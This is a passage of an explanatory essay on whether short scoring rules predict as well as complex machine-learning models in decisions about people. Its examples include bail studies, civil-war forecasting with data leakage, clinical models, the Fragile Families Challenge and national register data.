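The court releases anyone with 3 points or fewer. A 35-year-old man who has missed one court date has 3 points and is released, while a 25-year-old man with the same history has 4 points and needs bail. Of the people with 3 points whom judges had released, about 20% missed a court date.

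Jung and colleagues built and tested the rule on 165,000 cases of non-violent offences. They compared it with a random forest and a regression that could use 64 facts about the defendant and the charges. Whatever share of defendants a court might want to release, the two-fact rule led to almost the same rate of missed court dates as the random forest and a rate comparable to the regression's.

The rule also did better than the judges, who released 69% of defendants without bail. The overall rate of missed court dates was 13.3% under the judges. Under the rule, the court would release 79% of defendants, and the estimated rate would be 13.0%. One reason is that the judges were inconsistent. Some released over 90% of defendants and others only half. Judges also released young people with two or more missed court dates about as often as older people with one, although the younger group was much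 riskier.

The same method lost more accuracy on 21 public datasets, mostly from other fields. Its rules, which used at most five variables, had an average AUROC of 0.87, about the same as regressions on all the variables, while random forests averaged 0.92. Choosing a few variables and rounding their weights therefore lost little accuracy. Most of the loss probably came from adding up points, which misses interactions between variables. The gap of 0.05 is too large to count as close, so the near-tie on bail was better than this method's typical result.

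### Outcomes that nobody sees

If a judge jails someone until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. So if a new rule would release 100 people whom judges jailed, the records can't show how many of them would have missed court.

Jung and colleagues filled these gaps by fitting a regression to a separate part of the data to estimate how often each defendant would miss court if released and if given bail. They used the real outcome when the rule and the judge agreed, and the estimate when the two disagreed.

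This works only if the records contain everything important that the judge knew. If judges jailed people who seemed unreliable in person, the estimates for those people will be too optimistic. Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each judge separately. Some judges already agreed with the rule in nearly 80% of cases, so few of their outcomes had to be estimated, and the estimated rate of missed court dates was still between 12% and 14%. The estimates may also understate the random forest's advantage, because a regression might not reproduce any complicated pattern the forest had found among jailed defendants.

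*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of arrests in New York City, avoids some of this guesswork by comparing judges. Judges there see broadly similar mixes of cases, but some release many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The model picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The other 80 were really released, so their outcomes are known. If fewer of them miss court than the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge did. This test can't show what would have happened if the ten people the lenient judge jailed had been released.

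### What boosted trees added in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues' model used boosted trees and the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They estimated that a court following it could either reduce missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no more missed court dates. These estimates depend partly on predicted outcomes for people who stayed in jail, although the model also did better in the comparison between lenient and strict judges.

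Jung and colleagues' two-fact rule would have required bail for about a third fewer defendants, with no increase in missed court dates. The two studies used different cases and measures, so the difference between 42% and a third does not show how much complexity adds. But a large improvement over judges does not necessarily require a complex model.

Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the trees with a logistic regression. They used each model to pick out the riskiest defendants among those judges had released, then counted how many of these defendants missed court.

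| Group picked out as riskiest | Missed court, boosted trees | Missed court, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 56% | 46% |
| Top 25% | 30% | 28% |

The trees were much better at identifying the people at highest risk. Only about 31% of the people in the trees' top 1% were also in the regression's top 1%. The two models' top quarters contained mostly the same people, and the difference in missed court dates was small.

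This helps reconcile the two bail studies. A court that sets bail for a fifth or a quarter of defendants only needs to roughly separate higher from lower risks, and a short rule may do that almost as well as a complex model. If the court wanted to jail only one defendant in a hundred, the choice of model would matter much more. But Kleinberg and colleagues did not test a two-fact rule, which might have done worse than their regression.

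### A forecasting contest and newer tests

In 2021, the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a public forecasting contest. Entrants received records of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and predicted who would be arrested in each of the following three years. The main measure was the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which depends on calibration as well as ranking.

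Both readable and opaque models won prizes. *Predicting Recidivism in Georgia Using Lasso Regression Models with Several New Constructs* (2022) describes a winning entry that used lasso regression, which shrinks weights and sets many of them to zero. Other teams used boosted trees. One of these teams found that some variables it had made by hand, such as past arrests relative to age at release, were among its most useful. Like the short rules from Broward County, this variable combines age and criminal history.

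The contest shows that a regression can compete with boosted trees when skilled analysts prepare the variables, although the winning regression was not a simple rule. The contest is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because it had separate prizes for men and women, for different years and for different team sizes.

Among newer studies, the 2026 test of TT-Sparse described earlier gives the clearest comparison on the Broward County data. TT-Sparse's short rule set matched a deep network on AUROC, a measure that avoids the problems with yes-or-no accuracy. *Bias and fairness evaluation of predictive models of recidivism* (Abraham, 2026) compared a random forest, XGBoost and logistic regression. XGBoost was the most accurate, while logistic regression had a better balance of fairness across groups. The study appeared in a journal for high-school researchers, so it carries less weight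 than the others.

### What an arrest record measures

Apart from the bail studies, nearly all these comparisons use a new arrest or charge as the outcome. This measures new crime imperfectly, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police sometimes arrest people who did nothing. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, criticises researchers who use such datasets as benchmarks without accounting for these complexities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in a summary, describes the records as coming from "noisy measurements, individual judgements, and location-dependent context".

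Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime. Police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates will be 20% and 10%, and a perfectly calibrated model of rearrest will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though people in both reoffend at the same rate.

A complex model with detailed location data could learn this difference and get a higher AUROC than a short rule, without predicting crime any better. A short rule that counts earlier arrests would also be affected, because people in the first neighbourhood would have longer arrest records and so get more points. Both models would score higher for this when tested against later arrests.

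Records of missed court dates have fewer gaps, since the court knows who failed to appear. But they do not distinguish a defendant who fled the city from one who forgot the date or could not get time off work. A judge might want to jail the first and send the second a reminder, but a model trained on these records, whether it has two variables or 64, predicts only whether a defendant will miss a court date.

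## Why do published comparisons disagree?

A simple and a complex model can perform equally well in one study and very differently in the next. Sometimes the data differ, but often the researchers set up the comparison in a way that favored one model. In Christodoulou and colleagues' clinical review, for example, machine learning did better on average only in comparisons that may have been unfair.

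### Leakage

The most damaging flaw is *leakage*, which means that a model learns from information that would not be available when someone makes a real prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types, which fall into three groups:

- **The test cases influence the model.** This happens if researchers choose variables or fill in missing values before they set the test cases aside, or if the same record is in both the training and the test data.
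- **A variable gives away the outcome.** One study predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **The test cases differ from the cases the model is meant for.** They may date from before the training cases or come from the same patients. One autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its May 2024 update. It includes 48 of the 71 studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review. The true number is probably higher, because the list draws on existing reviews, and most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. But the count does not measure how often leakage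 changed which model scored higher, since leakage can also raise a simple model's score.

### The civil-war studies

Kapoor and Narayanan also looked closely at civil war prediction, in which political scientists use facts such as a country's income, its poverty rate and whether it is a democracy. Twelve recent papers in this field used a separate test set and shared their full code and data. Four of them, all published in leading journals, claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in those four papers and in none of the other eight.

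One of the four, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used variables that stood in for the outcome. The errors in the other three come from a single set of filled-in data. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in missing values with a program that used the training cases, the test cases and the outcomes of both, so the filled-in values differed between cases with and without a war. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, so their random forest was tested mostly on values derived partly from the outcomes. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training data.

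Kapoor and Narayanan reran the three analyses, first as published and then with the training and test cases kept apart. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the AUROCs.

| Study | Complex model, with leakage | Complex model, corrected | Best regression, with leakage | Best regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
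| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The complex model's lead disappeared in the first two studies and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in Wang's. On a separate test set, Wang's best complex model scored 0.77 and the regression 0.80. The regressions did this well even though they came from older papers and were designed to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

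The reanalysis refutes the claim that complex models were far better, but it is weaker evidence that simple models match them. The corrected test data for Muchlinski and colleagues still had 95% of their values missing, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they don't endorse using such data. Civil wars are also rare. In another of the twelve papers, the test set had only 11 outbreaks of war, so the model's AUROC of 0.85 had a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the twelve papers compared models without giving any measure of uncertainty. With so few wars, a study could easily miss a real AUROC advantage of 0.03 for either kind of model.

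### How a leak can help a flexible model more

In the data from Muchlinski and colleagues, the filled-in values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range. A random forest can assign a low risk to just that range. A plain logistic regression cannot, because it has one weight per variable, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the variable increases.

An invented example shows how much difference it can make to fill in missing data using the outcomes. A hospital has records of 1,200 patients, of whom 120 died. Half of the patients have a low, middle or high result on a blood test that is unrelated to survival, and the other half have no result. A program with access to the outcomes fills in the missing results, entering "middle" for patients who survived and "low" or "high" for those who died.

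| Blood test | Died, measured | Died, filled in | Survived, measured | Survived, filled in | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 180 | 0 | 22% |
| Middle | 20 | 0 | 180 | 540 | 3% |
| High | 20 | 30 | 180 | 0 | 22% |

Among the measured patients, 10% died in every row, so the test is worthless. But a decision tree with two splits can separate "middle" from the rest. Of the 120 patients who died, 100 had a low or high value, while 720 of the 1,080 survivors had a middle one. If we pair a random patient who died with a random survivor, the tree ranks them correctly 56% of the time and gives them the same risk 39% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.75.

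The regression scores 0.50 because low and high values are equally risky, so the best straight line is flat and gives every patient a risk of 10%. If the program fills the gaps in the test data in the same way, a researcher will report a lead of 0.25 for the tree, but both models would score 0.50 on new patients with real blood tests.

The size of the lead depends on how the leaked values relate to the outcome. If the program had entered "low" for survivors and "high" for those who died, both models would have scored 0.79. In the original example, a simple rule would also have scored 0.75 if it were a scorecard with separate points for each range.

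### Weak baselines and lucky winners

A complex model can also win because researchers put less work into the simpler one. Hu and colleagues point out that more than half of the studies in Christodoulou and colleagues' review did not clearly report how they tuned their models. In their test on seven datasets, Elhadri and colleagues tuned one setting for logistic regression and several for XGBoost.

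Other baselines lack information, as NEWS did against eCART, or flexibility, as the plain regression did in the Japanese study of healthcare costs.

Reporting the best test score from many models also favours the side with more models. Suppose ten models all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and chance moves each test score by about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 0.78 on average. Models tested on the same patients share much of their chance error, but even if three quarters of the variance were shared, the best score would still be about 0.015 too high on average. The INSEAD and Antwerp researchers chose their winners this way.

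Selective publication probably favors complex models too, since a new algorithm that only ties with an old regression makes a less interesting paper. This bias is hard to document because unpublished ties are hard to count. Registering studies in advance would help, but Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) note in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that prediction researchers rarely follow open-science practices. Kapoor and Narayanan cite evidence that findings that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that replicate. In one case, a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its data leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

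### Designs that favour the simple model

Small samples are the most common reason that comparisons favor simple models. Hu and colleagues cite a review in which 73% of clinical logistic regression models used data from fewer patients than the recommended minimum. Boosted trees generally need more data than regression, so datasets this small are a poor test of them.

Experts may have simplified the data before the comparison starts. Hu and colleagues describe typical clinical datasets as having a few meaningful variables with fairly linear effects, the conditions in which regression does best. The bias is clearer when researchers discard detail themselves, as Angelino and colleagues did by giving their random forest only yes-or-no facts about defendants.

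Familiar datasets can make the evidence look broader than it is. Dressel and Farid, Angelino and colleagues, and Soegeng and colleagues all tested small models on the Broward County records. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one method, but they cannot count as three independent tests, because any peculiarity of that county affects all of them. (Benchmark designers can cause the opposite problem by removing datasets on which simple models tie.)

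Finally, people who invent a transparent method often test it themselves, as with TT-Sparse and CORELS. They know how to get good results from their own method and may have less experience with its rivals. The same problem affects complex models such as eCART, which its seller's staff helped to test. This doesn't prove any of the results wrong, but an independent team would have to repeat the comparisons to find out.

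### A fair comparison, step by step

1. **Fix the margin.** Before fitting anything, the researchers write down which decision the model will support and how much accuracy they would give up for a simpler one, such as 0.01 AUROC. They publish this plan.

2. **Use the same cases and information.** Every variable must be known at the moment of the decision. If the complex model also has new data, the researchers fit both kinds of model with and without them.

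3. **Set aside a realistic test set.** It should come from a later period or another site, with no person in both sets. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against splitting one dataset in general, because this leaves less data for both building and testing. With records from several hospitals, researchers can fit the models on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

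4. **Learn everything from the training cases.** This includes the rules for filling gaps, choosing variables and cutting them into ranges.

5. **Make an equal effort on both sides.** Boosted trees get a proper search over their settings. The regression gets curves and a few plausible combinations of variables, and the short rule gets software that searches for the best one. Ideally, a supporter of each method prepares it.

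6. **Choose one model per side, then open the test set once.** The choice uses only training cases, for example by repeatedly holding back a tenth of them.

7. **Report more than the AUROC.** The researchers also compare calibration and count the missed cases and false alarms at the threshold that people will actually use.

8. **Give an interval for the difference.** They draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, allowing repeats, compute both AUROCs and subtract. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

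Separate intervals for two models can be misleading when both are tested on the same people. Two AUROCs may each be uncertain by 0.024. But if the models tend to misrank the same people, so that the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the AUROCs is uncertain by only about 0.01. A reader who sees the two intervals overlap could wrongly conclude that the difference is within the margin of error.

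Lynam and colleagues' diabetes study followed several of these steps, but its test group was too small to settle differences of 0.01.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

TRIPOD+AI is one of two guidelines that cover clinical prediction models of every kind, from regressions to neural networks. It lists 27 items that researchers should report. According to the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), they should refer to existing models and give "a clear justification for developing a new model" if one is already available. Researchers who compare several models should explain how they did it and what would count as superior performance. They should also report confidence intervals for each model's performance.

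None of this obliges them to run a comparison. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI covers reporting and does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. A team could cite an old point score, argue that it is outdated and never test it, and still complete the checklist. (Outside medicine, Princeton University's *REFORMS* offers similar reporting standards for research that uses machine learning.)

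*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a model and of the studies that test it. It has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Several would catch flaws described above, because they ask whether the variables were available at the time of use, whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided leakage, and whether they assessed performance appropriately, for example with calibration and net benefit.

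None of the assessment questions covers whether the model beat an existing or simpler one. Assessors consider a comparison model only in the preparatory step, when they define the purpose of their review, and then rate each model separately. A regression that fits only straight lines could lose marks for how it handled continuous variables, but no question covers whether the researchers tuned both models equally.

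The PROBAST tool also depends on what researchers disclose. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous pregnancy complication, used the older version because many of the studies reported too little about leakage, tuning and calibration. The new version would mostly have recorded missing information.

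## Why would a few variables predict as well as hundreds?

Flawed study designs explain some of the ties between simple and complex models, but the two often perform similarly in careful comparisons too. The best-known example is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers collected data on the families at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Before releasing the age-15 data, they invited other researchers to predict outcomes in it.

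### 12,942 variables against four

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised the contest and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Each team received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken job training. Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid predictions used complex machine-learning methods.

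The measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

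The organisers also fitted a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. This simple rule was only slightly worse than the best submission for each outcome, and it beat many of the others.

The teams also made similar predictions. Even the two most different submissions for an outcome were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth, and combining submissions hardly helped. All the teams had trouble predicting the same families. This suggests the main problem was too little information in the data, since 160 teams are unlikely to have all chosen the wrong algorithm.

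### The noise ceiling

If people with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict all of them correctly. Suppose half a population has a true risk of 30% and the other half 70%, and the answer to one yes-or-no question shows which group a person is in. The best prediction is "no" for the first group and "yes" for the second, which is right 70% of the time. The AUROC is also 0.70. A neural network with a thousand more variables can't do better if those variables add no information about the risk.

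Now suppose a second question splits each group in half. The 30% group divides into halves at 10% and 50%, and the 70% group divides into halves at 50% and 90%.

| Information | True risks | Best accuracy | Best AUROC | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One question | Half 30%, half 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Two questions | A quarter 10%, half 50%, a quarter 90% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

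The second question raises the AUROC by 0.10 but leaves the share of correct answers unchanged, because the best yes-or-no prediction stays the same whatever the answer to that question. For the same reason, yes-or-no accuracy did not reflect the value of extra facts in the rearrest studies.

The table also shows that a low R² doesn't make a model useless. With one question, perfect knowledge of everyone's risk gives an R² of only 0.16. The figure is even lower for rare events. If half of all families had a 2% risk of eviction and half had 10%, the best possible R² would be about 0.03, although the AUROC would be 0.68.

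Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error.

The irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with the same recorded facts. The learning error is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. In the 30% group above, the irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that predicts 40% for this group adds a learning error of (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01, for a total error of 0.22.

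"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these variables. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to treating the limit as fixed, because predictability depends on the information available. The second question in the example shows this. A tie between a simple rule and a complex model can't show that an outcome is mostly chance, since both models may lack the same important fact.

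A noise ceiling limits how much a complex model can outperform a simple rule, but the rule matches the model only if a few variables capture most of the differences in risk.

### Overlapping variables

A few facts often capture most of those differences, because the other variables largely repeat them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes drew attention to a related result, that the exact weights in a score often matter little if the score contains the right variables and each one counts in the right direction. In one of his examples, a score with equal weights correlated 0.48 with professors' later ratings of graduate students, while a score with regression weights correlated 0.38 when tested on students whose data had not been used to fit the weights.

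Suppose two variables have correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with each other. Once they are standardised, or put on the same scale, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the resulting score has a correlation of √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67 with the outcome. Equal weights give a correlation of (0.6 + 0.3) / √2 = 0.64, which is only 0.03 lower, even though the best weight for the first variable is twice that for the second.

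The result changes if the variables overlap. With a correlation of c between them, the best weight on the second variable is

(0.3 − 0.6c) / (1 − c²).

At c = 0.5, this is zero. The second variable still predicts the outcome by itself, but it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the first. The best score therefore uses only the first variable and has a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, compared with 0.52 for equal weights. So equal weights are safe only if the analyst has already removed variables that mostly repeat others.

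The same arithmetic shows what happens with many variables. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and 0.5 with every other variable. With k of them, the best possible R² is

R² = 0.16k / (1 + 0.5(k − 1)).

| Variables | Best possible R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.32 |

In this calculation, five variables explain more than four fifths as much of the variation as a hundred do. David Hand used a similar calculation in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) to argue that the first few variables usually bring most of the accuracy. The result depends on how much the variables overlap. If they were unrelated to each other, each would add 0.16 to the share of variation explained, and five would explain 80%.

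The variables in real data about people usually contain much of the same information, since income, education, housing and health tend to go together. A past value of the outcome often summarizes many of the other variables, as last year's costs did in the Japanese healthcare study.

None of this covers facts that matter only in combination, as safety and price did in the car ratings.

### Small samples and changing populations

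The table above assumes the analyst knows the best weights. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them with a regression, and each estimate is slightly wrong. For an ordinary regression with k variables fitted to n people, the unexplained variation for new people grows by a factor of roughly 1 + k / (n − k). Applying this factor to the same invented variables gives the following results.

| People used for fitting | R² on new people, 5 variables | R² on new people, 100 variables |
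|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

With 400 people, including the other 95 variables loses far more accuracy than it adds. The two regressions predict equally well at about 1,400 people, slightly more than the median of 1,250 patients in Christodoulou and colleagues' clinical review. Penalising large weights would reduce the loss. Giving every variable the same weight would nearly eliminate it, because the regression would then have only one weight to estimate. A score that added up all 100 variables would reach about 0.31 even with 400 people, but only because the variables in this example are equally useful.

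Flexible models have far more to estimate than simple rules do. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert could reduce the 12,942 Fragile Families variables to 1,000, a model with a weight for each variable and each pair of variables would have 500,500 weights. The contest provided outcomes for 2,121 families to learn from. Adding variables lowers the error that would remain even with unlimited data (irreducible error), but it can raise the error that comes from learning from limited data (learning error) by more.

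More data solves this problem only if new cases resemble the old ones. Hand argued in the same paper that they often don't, because lenders, hospitals and courts use a model on people who arrive after it was fitted. A complex model gets its extra accuracy from the finer details of the old data, and those details may change first. In one of his examples, a tree model predicted bad bank loans better than a linear one, but its advantage faded as newer customers applied.

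In the hip-fracture study, the short machine-learning model's lead faded in this way, but in the surgery benchmark of five million operations, the deep network was still ahead on operations from two years later. Whether a lead lasts depends on how much the population changes and whether the patterns behind it were real.

### Many nearly equal models

Another argument starts from the fact that many models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, develops the effect into a theory about simplicity.

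Take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and let L(f) be the error of model f on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a margin θ of the best:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + θ.

If the best tree misclassifies 33% of people and θ is one percentage point, every tree that misclassifies at most 34% belongs to the set.

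The existence proof assumes that every model in a complex class is close to a simpler one. Similarly, if every point in a county is within a mile of a bus stop, any circle in the county with a one-mile radius must contain a stop, and a region with room for four separate circles must contain at least four. In the proof, the region is the Rashomon set of the complex class, the bus stops are simpler models, and distance measures how much two models differ. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that the set contains at least as many simpler models as the number of such separate circles that fit inside it.

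This is a theorem, but it requires that the Rashomon set be large enough and that simpler models lie close to all the complex ones. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which an analyst can't assume holds on a new dataset. "Simpler" is also relative. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives the example of replacing a polynomial with one of lower degree, but the lower-degree polynomial could still be far too long to work out by hand.

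The next step is to explain why Rashomon sets should be large for decisions about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) and a report of Rudin's 2026 keynote, INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), describe this chain:

1. When outcomes are noisy, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample.
2. Complex models then do worse on new cases.
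3. The analyst responds by limiting the model's size, penalising complexity or switching to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best one.

The third step is a person's decision, so the chain as a whole is not a mathematical proof. The fourth step compares models only with the best in the simpler class, which may be worse than the best complex model. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* does prove one link directly, showing that in ridge regression, which penalises large weights, adding noise to the input variables increases the share of models that are nearly optimal. But the argument about loans and rearrests depends mostly on noise in the outcome rather than in the inputs.

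Rudin says more broadly, in the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that she and her collaborators have results showing that simple models will perform as well as complex ones "under very general conditions" when data are noisy. She explains that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple and complex models apart. Her students are working on proofs for other kinds of noise.

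That explanation is convincing for small datasets, but models that are hard to tell apart may still differ. With enough cases, a small difference can be detected even when outcomes are noisy, as it was in the surgery benchmark.

Noise doesn't make the underlying pattern simple either. For example, a risk could depend on ten independent yes-or-no facts, each true for half of all people, and be 70% for anyone with an odd number of true facts and 30% for everyone else. The noise ceiling would still be 0.70, but knowing any nine of the facts would reveal nothing about the risk, and a decision tree would need 1,024 leaves. Nobody expects loan defaults to follow such a pattern. The argument from noise therefore also depends on the observation that risks mostly rise or fall steadily with a few familiar facts.

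The evidence that simple models often do well on such problems is mostly empirical. In the keynote, Rudin cited scoring systems that fit on a single slide and matched opaque models on the FICO contest data. These scoring systems are much closer to a simple rule than the ten-scorecard model her team entered in 2018.

The theory is useful in practice even without a general proof. Rudin and colleagues note that before starting a slow search for a good short rule, it would help to know that one probably exists.

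### Forty families

Lundberg and colleagues returned to families from the Fragile Families study to find out why the predictions had failed. They held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They focused on the children's grades, for which the best submission had an R² of 0.19, and chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than that submission had predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know the predicted or actual grades.

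Some grades depended on events after age 9. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle and eventually dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, usually worked upstairs, where his parents could watch him. In the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with a prediction of 3.15.

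Other causes were present earlier, but the survey data didn't capture them. An elderly neighbour got a girl called Lola ready for school each morning while Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities. Lola's grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

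Each story in the interviews involved a different fact, which would help predict outcomes for very few other children. The interviews did not reveal a small set of missing variables that would have made the predictions much better. This supports the idea of a noise ceiling, at least for predictions six years ahead.

But we can't tell from the stories how high that ceiling is. Almost any life contains events that could explain a bad term at school, and the researchers didn't know how many children lost a father and kept up their grades. Forty families are also too few to estimate how much of the error came from later events and how much from questions the survey didn't ask. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the time span is very short, or when the past value of an outcome predicts its future value well.

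### 484 outcomes and one variable

Six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether the child ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their baseline was a regression on the single variable with the strongest linear relationship to the outcome in the training data.

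The selected complex procedure had a median R² of 0.03, and its median lead over the one-variable regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median lead was only 0.06. The one-variable regression did better for 31% of outcomes. It was one of the candidate models, but with so few families, the software often failed to select the best one.

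The complex procedure predicted the child's height with an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for the best single variable, the child's sex. Cantrell and colleagues then added one obvious variable to the single-variable regression, the child's height percentile at age 9, and it also reached 0.62. A large lead over a very weak baseline may disappear once someone adds the right second variable.

Some of the study's limits favour simple models. It used only 2,121 families, so flexible models had little data to learn from. The software also chose at most 50 variables, based on how strongly each was related to the outcome on its own, so it could have dropped variables that matter only in combination before any model was fitted. And although the winning regression has one variable, finding it required a survey with more than 15,000 to choose from.

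### Records of whole countries

National registers provide a better test of whether small samples are to blame. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of health, work and income for about six million people in Denmark. Its model, life2vec, processes a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes text. The study used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

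Life2vec scored 0.41 on a measure that resembles a correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, 11% better than baselines that included life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues present the result as evidence against the pessimistic conclusion of the Fragile Families Challenge. However, life2vec predicted death in middle age rather than grades or eviction, and its records included diagnoses, some of which are direct warnings of death. The result shows that detailed records make some outcomes more predictable, but not that the same records would have predicted Bella's grades.

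A Dutch contest allows a more direct comparison between few variables and many. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the contest used registers, with about four million people in the training data. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training data and 395 in the test data.

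| Data | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | Regression on basic facts, such as age, education and age of youngest child | 0.79 |
| Registers | Boosted trees, about 100 variables | 0.89 |
| Survey | Regression on basic facts | 0.69 |
| Survey | Regression on the person's stated plans for children | 0.85 |
| Survey | Boosted trees, 86 variables | 0.89 |

On the registers, the complex model clearly beat the regression, which used only a handful of basic facts, by 0.10 in a test of more than a million people. The gap in F1 score, the contest's main measure, looks even larger, at 0.59 against 0.19, but the winning team had tuned its threshold to raise that score, while the regression used a fixed 50%.

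It is less clear whether the trees predicted better because they had more variables or because they could combine them, since nobody reported results for boosted trees using the basic facts alone. The basic facts may also have been a poor choice. In the survey version, at least, they included marital status but not whether an unmarried person lived with a partner, an obvious thing to ask when predicting births.

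In the survey results, a regression on a single variable came within 0.04 of the best model. The variable combined people's answers about whether they expected to have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. The gap is just outside the range that counts as close, but only about 88 people in the test had a child, so the true gap could be noticeably smaller or larger. Without any questions about such plans, the F1 score of the winning team's model fell from 0.76 to 0.65, so the other variables could not replace what people said about their own intentions.

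The best register model's F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues trained it on a sample as small as the survey's, but adding people beyond about 100,000 improved it only marginally. More elaborate methods did no better. A network similar to life2vec and a large language model trained on written life histories both scored 0.57. The language model's own team attributed most of its score to a boosted-tree prediction included in the text.

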